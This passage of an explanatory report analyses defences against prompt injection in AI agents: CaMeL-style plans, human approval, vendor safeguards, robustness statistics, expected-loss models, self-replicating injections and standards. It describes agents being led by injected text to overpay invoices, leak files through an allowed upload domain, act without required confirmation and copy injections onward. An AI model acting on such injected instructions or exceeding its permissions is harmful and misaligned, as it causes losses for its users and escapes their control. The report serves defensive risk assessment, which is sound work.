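In a CaMeL-style design, the privileged model sees only the request and writes something like this:

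```
invoice = find_email(sender="Harbour Print", month="this month")
amount = quarantined_model("Find the total due", invoice, format=number)
pay(account=saved_account("Harbour Print"), amount=amount)
show_user(quarantined_model("Summarise this invoice", invoice))
```

The policy allows payments only to accounts the user has already saved, with a limit of $500 per request. The amount comes from untrusted text, so the designer has made an explicit exception for it. The summary appears as plain text without links or images.

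| Harm or task | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding the mailbox to an attacker | Impossible | The plan has no step that sends email |
| Paying the attacker's bank account | Impossible | The account comes from the saved list |
| Deleting other emails | Impossible | The plan has no delete step |
| Paying $480 instead of $180 | Possible | The false amount is below the limit |
| Paying a fake or duplicate invoice | Possible | The payment itself follows the policy |
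| Telling the user that the bill was $180 after paying $480 | Possible | The quarantined model writes the summary |
| Paying a new supplier | No longer works automatically | The account isn't on the saved list |
| "Do whatever my accountant's email asks" | No longer works | The steps would have to come from the email |

"Impossible" here means the model can't cause the harm as long as the software works and the user's saved details are correct. The limit also caps the overpayment at $320. The money would go to Harbour Print's real account, so an outside attacker would gain nothing, but a dishonest supplier would profit.

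Both successful attacks on Randori in the table of banking results were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues report that other systems that track data, including CaMeL, have the same problem. If the user has told the agent to trust a bill, no label can show whether it is genuine.

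Ordinary software can check the payment against a second source. If the company's accounts contain a purchase order for $180, the software can refuse any other amount and check that nobody has already paid the order. It can also write the confirmation from the payment record, which removes the misleading summary. The model then only has to find the invoice, but the company has to keep accurate purchase orders.

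### Human approval

When a policy check fails, most of these designs ask the user for approval, so stopping the attack then depends on the user noticing it. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but they assume that a person would stop every malicious tool call sent for approval.

The evidence suggests that people often approve dangerous commands when asked for permission. Anthropic's test compared auto mode with 1,053 paid developers. Partway through an ordinary coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a dangerous command, and about 910 of the developers approved it.

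People did better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day with 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Based on Yan's figures, about 40% of the overreaching actions went ahead when people decided on each action separately, and 46% when a model reviewed them. The day was short and the approval requests described each action plainly, which may explain why human approval worked better than in Anthropic's test. No attacker was trying to mislead anyone, so a real attack could have done more damage.

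A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. So fewer requests don't automatically lead to more careful decisions.

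Human approval probably becomes a weaker control over time as reviewers get used to giving it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined human reviews of code written by AI agents and found that approvals rose while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of this may be justified trust in agents that had done good work, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also checking less carefully. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave another reason to doubt approvals as a control. One had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary.

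Even an attentive user may not have enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request contained too little information, for example when it showed a routine-looking command that ran a script but not what the script did. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can hide data in an email using characters that don't appear on screen, so reading the draft wouldn't reveal the leak.

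In the invoice example, the request "Pay Harbour Print $480?" repeats the attacker's number, and the user may well approve it without opening the invoice. A better request would show that the amount came from an email and put the $180 from the purchase order next to it. Kolluri and colleagues similarly suggest showing users the source and labels of the data, since attackers can't change the labels.

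The system can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user reads and approves the email once, and the agent carries out all ten. This saves nine requests, but a user who misses a malicious task authorises it along with the rest.

### What products had adopted by 2026

The strictest control in a widely used assistant is probably ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it disables some tools and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that browsing sends no live requests outside the company's network. This cuts the third element of the trifecta without relying on a model's judgement. An injection in a stored page can still distort the answer. OpenAI says most users don't need the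 mode, and Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Coding agents combine several controls. Yan describes Claude Code's fixed rules for allowing, asking about or denying particular commands, files and web domains, and a sandbox that limits what its code can reach. OpenAI's Codex also has fixed policies and a sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode adds a model's judgement, so it belongs with the probabilistic screens. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code can read without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

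Some of these controls have had gaps. Claude Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a list of approved domains, but the list included Anthropic's own file-upload service. In January 2026, researchers at PromptArmor showed that an injection could supply the attacker's access key and make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain external images, and opening such an email could send an attacker links to the user's files.

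As far as public descriptions show, these products restrict tools, files and addresses but don't track labels through the data as CaMeL does. A company that wants label tracking for its invoice assistant would probably have to build much of it, and someone would have to write and update the policies.

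## What do vendors say about the risk that remains?

Vendors admit that some injections will succeed. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A month earlier, Anthropic wrote in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* that a 1% attack success rate is a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune.

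Other vendors take a similar position. Microsoft designs Copilot's defences on the assumption that some injections will get through. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quotes Mick McNeil, whose London startup sells banks software for controlling AI agents: "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". According to VentureBeat, Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet but claimed only "increased resistance" to prompt injection.

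No vendor promises zero risk, so customers can't use that to choose between products. Vendors differ more in what they measure, which safeguards they turn on by default, and what they expect customers to do.

### Anthropic: a warning and an advertisement

When Anthropic began piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025, it wrote that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. Two days earlier, Willison had predicted that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated that prediction but credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks.

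The Claude in Chrome extension is now available on every paid plan. Anthropic says in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that improved defences gave it the confidence to release the product, although it still calls prompt injection a "moving target". By default, a classifier now checks Claude's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode, instead of the user approving each one. Users can switch back to manual approval. People approve many dangerous commands when asked, so the new default may well be safer, but it makes users more dependent on Anthropic's classifier.

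The support page, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, is more cautious than the announcement. Anthropic tells users there that "the risk is not zero" and that a new kind of attack could steal their data. It strongly advises against using the extension to manage:

- financial accounts or investments
- legal documents or contracts
- medical information
- work accounts with sensitive company data
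- sites that contain other people's personal information

This advice seems to conflict with the announcement, which promotes using the extension with internal dashboards, older business systems and vendor portals through the customer's existing logins. Many of those presumably hold sensitive company data, so a company that followed the advice would have to give up much of what the announcement offers. Anthropic partly resolves the conflict by recommending that organisations with such data use a restrictive allowlist, so that Claude can only open approved tools.

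The extension is off by default in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. An administrator can turn it on, but the agreement on Anthropic's handling of patient data still does not cover it.

Anthropic gives similar warnings about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that the harm from an injection depends on what Claude can read and do, and Anthropic leaves both largely to the customer. Users choose which folders, apps and sites Claude can use. They also choose whether Claude approves its own actions after a safety check, asks the user each time, or skips approvals, in which case nothing checks its actions. In every mode, Claude must ask before permanently deleting a file.

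Some of these settings cover less than a customer might expect. Cowork lets customers restrict network access, but the restriction doesn't apply to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or connectors for outside services, including Claude in Chrome. Anthropic separately limits the fetching tool to search results and addresses the user has shared.

Anthropic makes customers responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including purchases, messages and scheduled tasks. Scheduled tasks can run while the user is away, so an injection may take effect with nobody watching. Anthropic therefore advises against scheduling anything that reads sensitive files, sends messages or spends money.

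### OpenAI: optional restrictions and risk labels

OpenAI publishes less advice about which uses to avoid and more about how to use an agent. It recommends staying logged out of websites when the task doesn't need an account, reading confirmation requests carefully, and giving specific instructions instead of telling the agent to review the user's emails and take whatever action is needed. The company concedes in *Understanding prompt injections* that this guidance may not prevent every attack.

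By default, OpenAI's agents have a confirmation policy that tells the model when to stop and ask, for example before some purchases and messages. The policy is part of the model's instructions, so it isn't a deterministic control. OpenAI tested it on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of data leaks barely changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). These tasks measured the agent's own mistakes more than its resistance to attackers, but they show that a model with a confirmation policy can still act without permission.

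OpenAI makes stricter protection optional through Lockdown Mode, described above, which limits or turns off most of ChatGPT's agent features. It also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, such as network access for its coding agent Codex. It argues that users should be able to decide whether to accept these risks. OpenAI will remove a label once it judges that the safeguards are good enough for general use, but it gives no success rate or other threshold for that decision.

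The table sets out the positions of four vendors.

| Vendor | What it admits | Safeguards on by default | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unlikely ever to be fully solved | Trained resistance, monitoring, link checks, confirmation policy | Staying logged out, reviewing confirmations, turning on Lockdown Mode |
| Anthropic | "The risk is not zero" | Trained resistance, content screening, action screening in automatic mode, permission before deleting files | Choosing folders, sites and approval mode; avoiding sensitive uses; responsibility for all actions |
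| Microsoft | Some injections will get through | Input screening and blocking of outside images in Copilot | For developers, updating their frameworks and treating any value the model can influence as hostile |
| Deliverance AI | No vendor can catch every injection | Content screening; requests blocked if a safety check is down | Approving tools and data, naming people to sign off important steps |

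Deliverance AI's rule for a failed safety check is useful to know because vendors rarely advertise this detail. When a screen stops working, software can either block content or let it through, and letting it through removes the protection without warning. McNeil also said that customers can stop a single run, one agent or all agents at once, but he wouldn't discuss what had triggered a stop in any live deployment, which makes it hard to judge how well the controls work in practice.

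### Is prompt injection like a scam?

OpenAI compares prompt injection to social engineering most fully in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Early attacks were often bare commands, which newer models resist better. According to OpenAI, the most effective real-world attacks now resemble messages a con artist would send to an employee.

In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Its ordinary action items were mixed with text saying that the reader's AI assistant had "full authorization" to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

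OpenAI argues that a filter checking such an email has to do something close to detecting a lie, often without the information it would need. The refund email that claimed a department head's approval posed the same problem. OpenAI therefore treats the agent like a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so its software caps the refunds and flags suspicious messages. For ChatGPT, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party. If it finds any, it blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation.

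This use of the comparison supports continuous defence and limits on what a deceived agent can do. Companies reduce their losses from fraudulent emails by training staff, capping payments and responding to new tricks, even though they don't expect to stop every one. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to eventually resist manipulation better than a person, but adds that using such a model won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

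The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, and people can learn to recognise them. Prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the product, so the vendor is responsible for fixing it. In The Decoder's view, treating the two as equivalent shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it's acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do too.

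Outside experts made related points to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. George Chalhoub of University College London said that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, argued that automated attack-hunting catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He doubted that the benefits of AI browsers yet outweighed the risks for everyday users.

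The Decoder is right about responsibility but less convincing about the remedy. No vendor has a complete technical fix for the model, and OpenAI's customer-service example relies on limits in software that the vendor or the employer controls, rather than on training users. A critic should want the limits there. The comparison with employees also understates one danger. An email that fools one employee may not fool the next, but thousands of customers may run the same model with the same weakness.

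The criticism applies better to some of vendors' advice to users. In January 2026, Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* noted that Anthropic placed much of the responsibility for using Cowork safely on its users, who were supposed to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". VentureBeat reported Willison's objection that this isn't fair to people who aren't programmers. Anthropic's current guidance still includes the advice, and also tells users that they shouldn't expect to check every command and that Claude could act on an injection before they notice.

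Vendors have a good reason to leave some decisions to customers. Anthropic can't know which of a company's folders hold salary records, and OpenAI can't know whether a task is worth connecting a mailbox for. A customer can decide what access to grant before the agent starts. Spotting an attack while the agent works is much harder, because the user may never see the hostile text and often doesn't know what normal behaviour looks like. Making customers responsible for the access they grant is therefore reasonable, but relying on them to detect attacks is much less so.

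### How "99% robust" can mislead

A robustness score means little unless the reader knows what the vendor counted. Anthropic's 1% rate from November 2025, for example, is the share of all the attacks the model encountered that succeeded, although the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. As with the doctored CVs, such a rate doesn't show how many environments the attacker broke. The product would be "99% robust" whether the attacker broke every environment once or broke only one in 100, on every attempt.

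The choice of attacks matters just as much, and OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary widely with it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August version resisted every known attack on connectors, which link ChatGPT to other apps. In July, OpenAI highlighted that the model had resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. But as described earlier, it did much worse against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, on Gray Swan's benchmark and in the message-board test.

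OpenAI stopped using the connector test for GPT-6 Astra because recent models score too close to 100% to be compared. The 99.95% figure covers users attacking their own assistant, so it is the wrong one for someone deploying an agent that reads email. The indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often as those direct ones.

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 3% of the time. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the measured success rate for 15 attempts was 8.5%. The two results don't conflict, because the attacks and scenarios differ, but a customer who saw only the 99.79% figure would probably expect less risk than the Gray Swan benchmark showed.

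A safeguard can also look much better against old attacks than against new ones. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the best safeguards then available cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic later tested the same model against stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, which succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the November 2025 safeguards. The safeguards stopped about five-sixths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first test, but only about one in 20 in the second. Anthropic had also left extended thinking off in the 2025 test, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

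Anthropic has since retired its original browser test because no attack succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. This was sensible, since a test that every model passes can't guide improvements. But in the new test, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded, so a customer who had seen only the old test would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no safeguards in the browser.

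The support page for Claude in Chrome gives an attack success rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8, without the number of attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's system card reports one success in 1,290 attempts, or 0.078%, for that model with auto mode on and thinking off. The match may be a coincidence, because the support page refers to tests that combine known effective techniques, which sounds more like the older automated attacker. If the figure comes from that single success, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.37%, even on the same kind of attack.

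Scores can exaggerate the danger as well. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are shares of attack attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. If an agent reads 10,000 documents, and 10 of them contain an injection with a 1% chance of working, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. Applying the 1% to every document would give 100. But the vendor can't supply the number of hostile documents, because it depends on who has a reason to attack each customer.

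### What a useful disclosure would contain

A customer needs to know which product and settings the vendor tested, where the attacker could place text, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could adapt to the default safeguards. The vendor should define what counted as a success, then report how many attempts succeeded and in how many scenarios at least one attempt succeeded, with those safeguards on and off. It should also report how much harmless work the safeguards block, because an agent that refuses most tasks could otherwise get an excellent score.

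In February 2026, VentureBeat compared the disclosures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Only Anthropic had published attack success rates for each type of agent, for repeated attempts, and with and without safeguards. OpenAI has since published some of the missing figures. The table also includes newer publications, such as the Google DeepMind paper on agent swarms discussed earlier.

| Disclosure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
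|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates for browser, coding and computer-use agents | Yes | Combined score on Gray Swan's benchmark | Not in the Gemini 3 model card |
| Rates for repeated attempts | Yes, up to 200 | Yes, up to 15 | Not in the model card, but up to 25 in the research paper |
| Results with and without safeguards | Yes | With safeguards for GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark | Both in the research paper, but with different attackers |
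| Tests with an adaptive attacker | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI also trains its models against that attacker | Yes, in the research paper |

Google's research paper gives much more useful numbers than the Gemini 3 model card, which reports only improvements over earlier models. An improvement is hard to interpret without a starting point, since halving the attack success rate could mean going from 60% to 30% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. But the paper's tests used simulated office and travel tasks, so a customer would have to work out how the results apply to a particular Google product.

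Microsoft publishes severity ratings for flaws such as EchoLeak, which help customers decide how urgently to respond to a known problem. The ratings don't measure how often a new attack would succeed against Copilot.

Shared tests make it easier to compare vendors. In its competition, Gray Swan applied the same success criterion to every company's models, including Google's, and published the number of attempts and scenarios. Staff from several developers helped write the paper by Dziemian and colleagues, but nobody from Google or Microsoft is listed as an author.

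Anthropic's system card comes closest to a useful disclosure, and the company's separate account of auto mode also reports how many harmless actions the classifier blocks. When 0.3% of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 with safeguards on, Anthropic checked the successes by hand and reported that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. But it hasn't stated whether the red-teamers in the browser test could refine their attacks against auto mode. Most people who install the Chrome extension will probably see the support page, which gives a single figure of 0.08%, rather than the system card.

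## How should an organisation decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable?

Under David C's test, an organisation first reduces the likelihood and impact of an attack as far as it can. If the system's security still can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system "may not be a good use case" for a language model. The test sets no threshold, so the people who own the risk have to estimate it and decide how much to accept. He adds that they need to know in advance that no product they buy will remove the risk completely.

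### Five questions about the system

An organisation can start without knowing any attack success rate. The table compares two systems at an imaginary company that receives documents from outside.

| Question | Read-only summariser | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| How much untrusted content does it read? | Every incoming document | Every incoming invoice and email |
| What is the worst action its permissions allow? | Giving an employee a false summary | Paying an attacker |
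| Can the company reverse the damage? | Usually, if nobody has acted on the summary | Only if the bank recovers the money |
| How would the company notice? | Someone opens the original document | Someone checks payments against orders |
| What would recovery involve? | Reading the document again | Stopping payments, tracing the affected ones and clearing the agent's memory |

The answer to the second question depends on what the system is permitted to do, rather than what it usually does. If a payment tool can spend the whole balance of an account, the worst case is losing that balance, even if no invoice has ever exceeded $5,000, because the company should assume that an attacker could use the tool directly.

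For some systems, these answers are enough to decide. If the company could not survive one successful attack, for example because it would lose its entire balance, a low attack success rate is not enough, since no test can show that the rate is zero. The company should use a deterministic control to remove the permission that makes the loss possible, or do the work without a language model. It can include harms it could survive in an estimate of expected loss.

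### An expected-loss example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a system handles 50,000 tasks a day, 0.1% of them contain an attack, and 0.2% of the attacks succeed. The expected number of compromises a year is

$$50{,}000 \times 365 \times 0.001 \times 0.002 = 36.5$$

or about 37. If 5% of attacks succeed, it is about 910.

Both success rates are close to results from real tests. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, and TechRepublic reports rates of 2.94–3.77% for the GPT-5.6 models. But those tests used OpenAI's scenarios, so a company should replace these rates with results from tests of its own scenarios.

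The share of tasks that contain an attack is harder to estimate. In the study described at the start, roughly one résumé in 1,400 (0.07%) contained a hidden instruction. The rate for invoices could be higher or lower, and attackers have a stronger motive to target an agent that can move money than a tool that screens résumés.

The next table estimates the cost of the compromises in dollars. It assumes that a false summary wastes $20 of an employee's time and that an attacker who controls the payment agent steals $20,000 on average, or $500 if software enforces a spending limit.

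| System | Loss per compromise | Yearly loss at 0.2% success | Yearly loss at 5% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only summariser | $20 | $730 | $18,250 |
| Payment agent, no limit | $20,000 | $730,000 | $18.25 million |
| Payment agent, $500 limit | $500 | $18,250 | $456,250 |

The spending limit cuts the loss by a factor of 40, while reducing the attack success rate from 5% to 0.2% cuts it by a factor of 25. The limit is also easier to verify, because the company can inspect the code that enforces it.

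The spending limit also has to cover the total. An attacker who can trigger 40 payments of $500 still gets $20,000, so the company needs limits per task, per recipient and per day.

The limit also costs staff time. If 1% of tasks involve a legitimate payment above $500, staff must handle 500 such payments a day. At three minutes each and $40 an hour, that comes to $365,000 a year. With a 0.2% attack success rate, the limit prevents about $712,000 of losses, so the net saving is about $347,000, much less than the table suggests. A company with many large invoices might do better with a higher limit.

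The $20 cost of a false summary is the least certain figure in the table, because it applies only if someone notices the mistake. If a manager relies on the summary and signs a bad contract, the loss could be thousands of times larger, even though the summariser has no tools.

Industry averages are a poor substitute for this exercise. Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average prompt injection breach costs $5.89 million. At that average, 37 compromises a year would cost about $215 million, which is absurd for the summariser. The IBM figure presumably reflects incidents serious enough for a company to treat as a breach.

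### Why the average can mislead

The calculation assumes that attacks are random, but attackers choose their targets. An average success rate of 0.2% could mean that attacks succeed 10% of the time on 2% of task types and never on the rest. If attackers find the weak types and send the same 50 attacks a day only to those, the company should expect about 1,825 compromises a year instead of 37. Such clustering is realistic, since all the successful browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 without safeguards were in 11 of 129 scenarios.

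If an attack method starts to make money, more people will use it, so the share of tasks under attack will rise along with the success rate. The estimate of 910 compromises at 5% success could therefore be too low.

Another problem is that one text can reach many users. If 37 compromises a year happen independently, the company will see between 25 and 48 in most years and can budget for them. Suppose instead that they come in batches of 365, because a single malicious document reaches many copies of the agent at once. One batch every ten years gives the same average. In general, if compromises come in batches of $m$ and the yearly average is $\lambda$, the variance is

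$$\lambda m$$

compared with $\lambda$ when they are independent. The company would have about a 90% chance of a year with no compromises at all. In a year with one batch, it would lose $7.3 million without the spending limit, or $182,500 with it.

A few years without incidents are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. In the August 2026 blog post *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler suggests that attackers may be collecting email addresses and other targets now and waiting until most people have AI reading their messages. This is speculation, but if he is right, past losses would be almost useless for predicting future ones.

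### Injections that spread between agents

A compromised agent might also pass the injection on. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes a report that OpenAI published on 25 September, in which GPT-Red found injections that made an agent carry out the attacker's task and copy the injection into its own output. Depending on the test, the copy was in an email, a file, a code comment or a Slack message. In the simplest case, an agent replied to an email and quoted the original message in full, including the injection.

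The evidence so far is limited. The agents worked with simulated tools, and OpenAI's examples show a single agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. The models were internal versions based on GPT-5.4-mini and, in the Slack test, GPT-5.5. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), which quotes the same report, says OpenAI has seen no sign of these attacks in real incidents. OpenAI discovered them in June while training GPT-5.6 and now includes self-replication among GPT-Red's goals so that future models learn to resist it.

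OpenAI published the finding because it considers the attack type new, according to Cross, but the basic idea is older. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* covered a laboratory demonstration by three Israeli researchers, who designed prompts that a model would repeat in its output, passing them to other agents.

A standard calculation from the study of epidemics shows when spreading matters. Let $R$ be the average number of other agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. If $R$ is below 1, one initial compromise leads on average to a total of

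$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

compromises. Suppose each compromised agent sends the injection to 20 other agents. With a 0.2% success rate, $R$ is 0.04 and the total is about 1.04, so spreading hardly changes the expected loss. With a 5% success rate, $R$ is 1, and the formula no longer gives a finite total. The outbreak can then keep growing until it runs out of agents or someone stops it.

This probably understates the danger, because an injection that has already worked on one copy of a model is much more likely than an average attack to work on another. If it succeeds half the time, $R$ is 10. Limiting how many messages an agent can send without approval reduces $R$ directly. At one message per agent, even this injection would have an $R$ of 0.5 and cause two compromises on average.

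### Writing a requirement that someone can test

"The agent must never follow an injected instruction" is a poor requirement because no test can confirm it. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a particular use and attacker, and naming who reviews the errors. An absolute rule still makes sense for actions that software can check exactly, as the theorem on monitors showed.

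A company can work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept. If it can tolerate a yearly loss of $L$, expects $A$ attacks a year and would lose $\lambda$ from each success, the highest tolerable success rate is

$$\sigma = \frac{L}{A\lambda}$$

In the example, 0.1% of the 18.25 million yearly tasks involve an attack, which makes 18,250 attacks a year. If the company can tolerate a loss of $50,000 a year, the attack success rate must be below 0.014% for the payment agent without a limit. With the $500 limit, a rate of 0.55% is low enough.

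That difference also determines whether testing is practical. By the rule of three, the company would need about 21,900 independent failed attacks to support a claim of 0.014%, but only about 550 to support 0.55%. The spending limit therefore makes the agent safer and allows the company to check the requirement with an ordinary test.

A requirement for the payment agent might read:

- **Use:** The agent processes supplier emails with its normal tools, settings and safeguards.
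- **Attacker:** The attacker can send emails, knows the agent's instructions, sees its replies and has 100 attempts in each scenario.
- **Tolerated error:** The attacker causes an unauthorised payment in no more than 0.55% of attempts and at least once in no more than 5% of scenarios.
- **Absolute rules:** Software blocks any payment above $500 or to an account that the company hasn't saved.
- **Usefulness:** The agent correctly processes at least 95% of ordinary invoices within those rules.
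- **Review:** A named manager examines every unauthorised payment and can suspend the agent.

The limit on scenarios matters because an agent could meet the 0.55% target while failing badly on one kind of invoice. To support the 5% figure, the company needs to test about 60 scenarios with no successful attacks, or about 95 if the attacker succeeds in one. Attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so 60 scenarios with 100 attempts each provide much less evidence than 6,000 independent attempts.

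The usefulness target stops the developer from passing the test with an agent that refuses most invoices. Amer and colleagues argue that mistaken refusals can also cause harm. For example, a filter that blocks suspicious emails might hold back a supplier's warning that someone is sending fake invoices in its name.

### Logging and failed attempts

David C advises organisations to work out what normal use looks like and log enough to spot anything unusual. The logs might include the model's full input and output and every tool call. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds. In the invoice example, a blocked payment to an unknown account should be rare in ordinary work, so the company could respond to one by suspending the agent's payments, saving the document and searching other mailboxes for the same text.

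The company won't always get this warning. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of the office vending machine and watched the copy's tool calls before successfully attacking the real one. An attacker with a good copy can make mistakes there without the company seeing them. However, OpenAI had given GPT-Red a description of the system, which an outsider would first have to obtain.

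Permitted actions also need monitoring, because an alarm that reacts only to blocked actions would miss attacks that use approved commands. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attacker needed.

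Fogel also recommends monitoring and automatic containment that work as fast as the agents do. Suppose an attack triggers one $500 payment a minute. The company loses $5,000 if software stops the attack after ten minutes, but $240,000 if it runs overnight for eight hours before an employee finds it. Fogel also suggests short-lived credentials, which limit how long an attacker can use any that the agent leaks.

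An attacker could exploit automatic containment by triggering the alarm to stop a company from paying its bills. It may be better to suspend only payments that resemble the suspicious one, unless the attack is spreading.

### Retesting after changes

A test result applies only to the version the company tested. Some newer models have been much less resistant than their predecessors, as Claude Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards. If an update raised the success rate in the example from 0.2% to 5%, expected compromises would rise from 37 to 910 a year, even if the company itself changed nothing.

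*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, requires companies to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version, test its security again, and give customers early access so they can prepare. A company that can choose its model version should keep the old one until the new one has passed its tests.

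The standard also requires companies to reassess the risks whenever they add or change a setting, even if the model stays the same. Giving the payment agent a memory or connecting it to a second mailbox would count. The new test should include new attacks alongside the old ones, because a model may have learned to resist the old ones specifically.

### What standards and law require

The ETSI standard EN 304 223 succeeds the technical specification TS 104 223 from April 2025. That specification has 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions, covering a system from design to disposal. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK government planned to update its own code of practice on AI security to match the new standard.

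The standard distinguishes developers, who create or adapt an AI system, from system operators, who deploy it. A company that builds its own payment agent on a vendor's model would normally be both. In its text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Subject | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Grant only what the system needs, after assessing the risk | – |
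| Unresolved threats | Developers tell operators, who tell users | Describe the possible impact and what users can do |
| Testing | Test before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Monitoring | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches |
| Recovery | Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Make sure a known good state can be restored |

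A company can therefore meet the logging requirement without looking at the logs, which would defeat the purpose of logging for prompt injection. The rule on unresolved threats presumably covers almost every product that reads untrusted content, because no developer can fully resolve prompt injection.

The standard doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. Operators choose their controls based on cost and their own risk tolerance, and one provision states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite those controls. Compliance therefore shows that a company followed a sensible process, but not that its agent is safe enough for a particular job.

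The US standards agency NIST takes a similar approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, under which organisations set their own risk tolerance and document the residual risk for buyers and users. OWASP's guidance on prompt injection is more specific about controls. It recommends giving an application as few privileges as possible, requiring human approval for high-risk actions and testing with simulated attacks.

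The EU AI Act is binding law, but its strictest security rules apply only to high-risk systems. Providers of those systems must reduce risks until the residual risk is acceptable, and make the systems resilient to outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change their behaviour. Deployers must monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months. Software that screens job applications generally counts as high-risk, so the Act's high-risk rules would probably cover the recruitment assistant but not an ordinary invoice agent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules, so companies need to check which ones already apply.

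According to ETSI, the parties it calls "system operators" can be "deployers" under the AI Act, and can also become "providers" if they change the system. A company that customises a vendor's agent may therefore take on more duties than it expects.

### Who answers for the losses?

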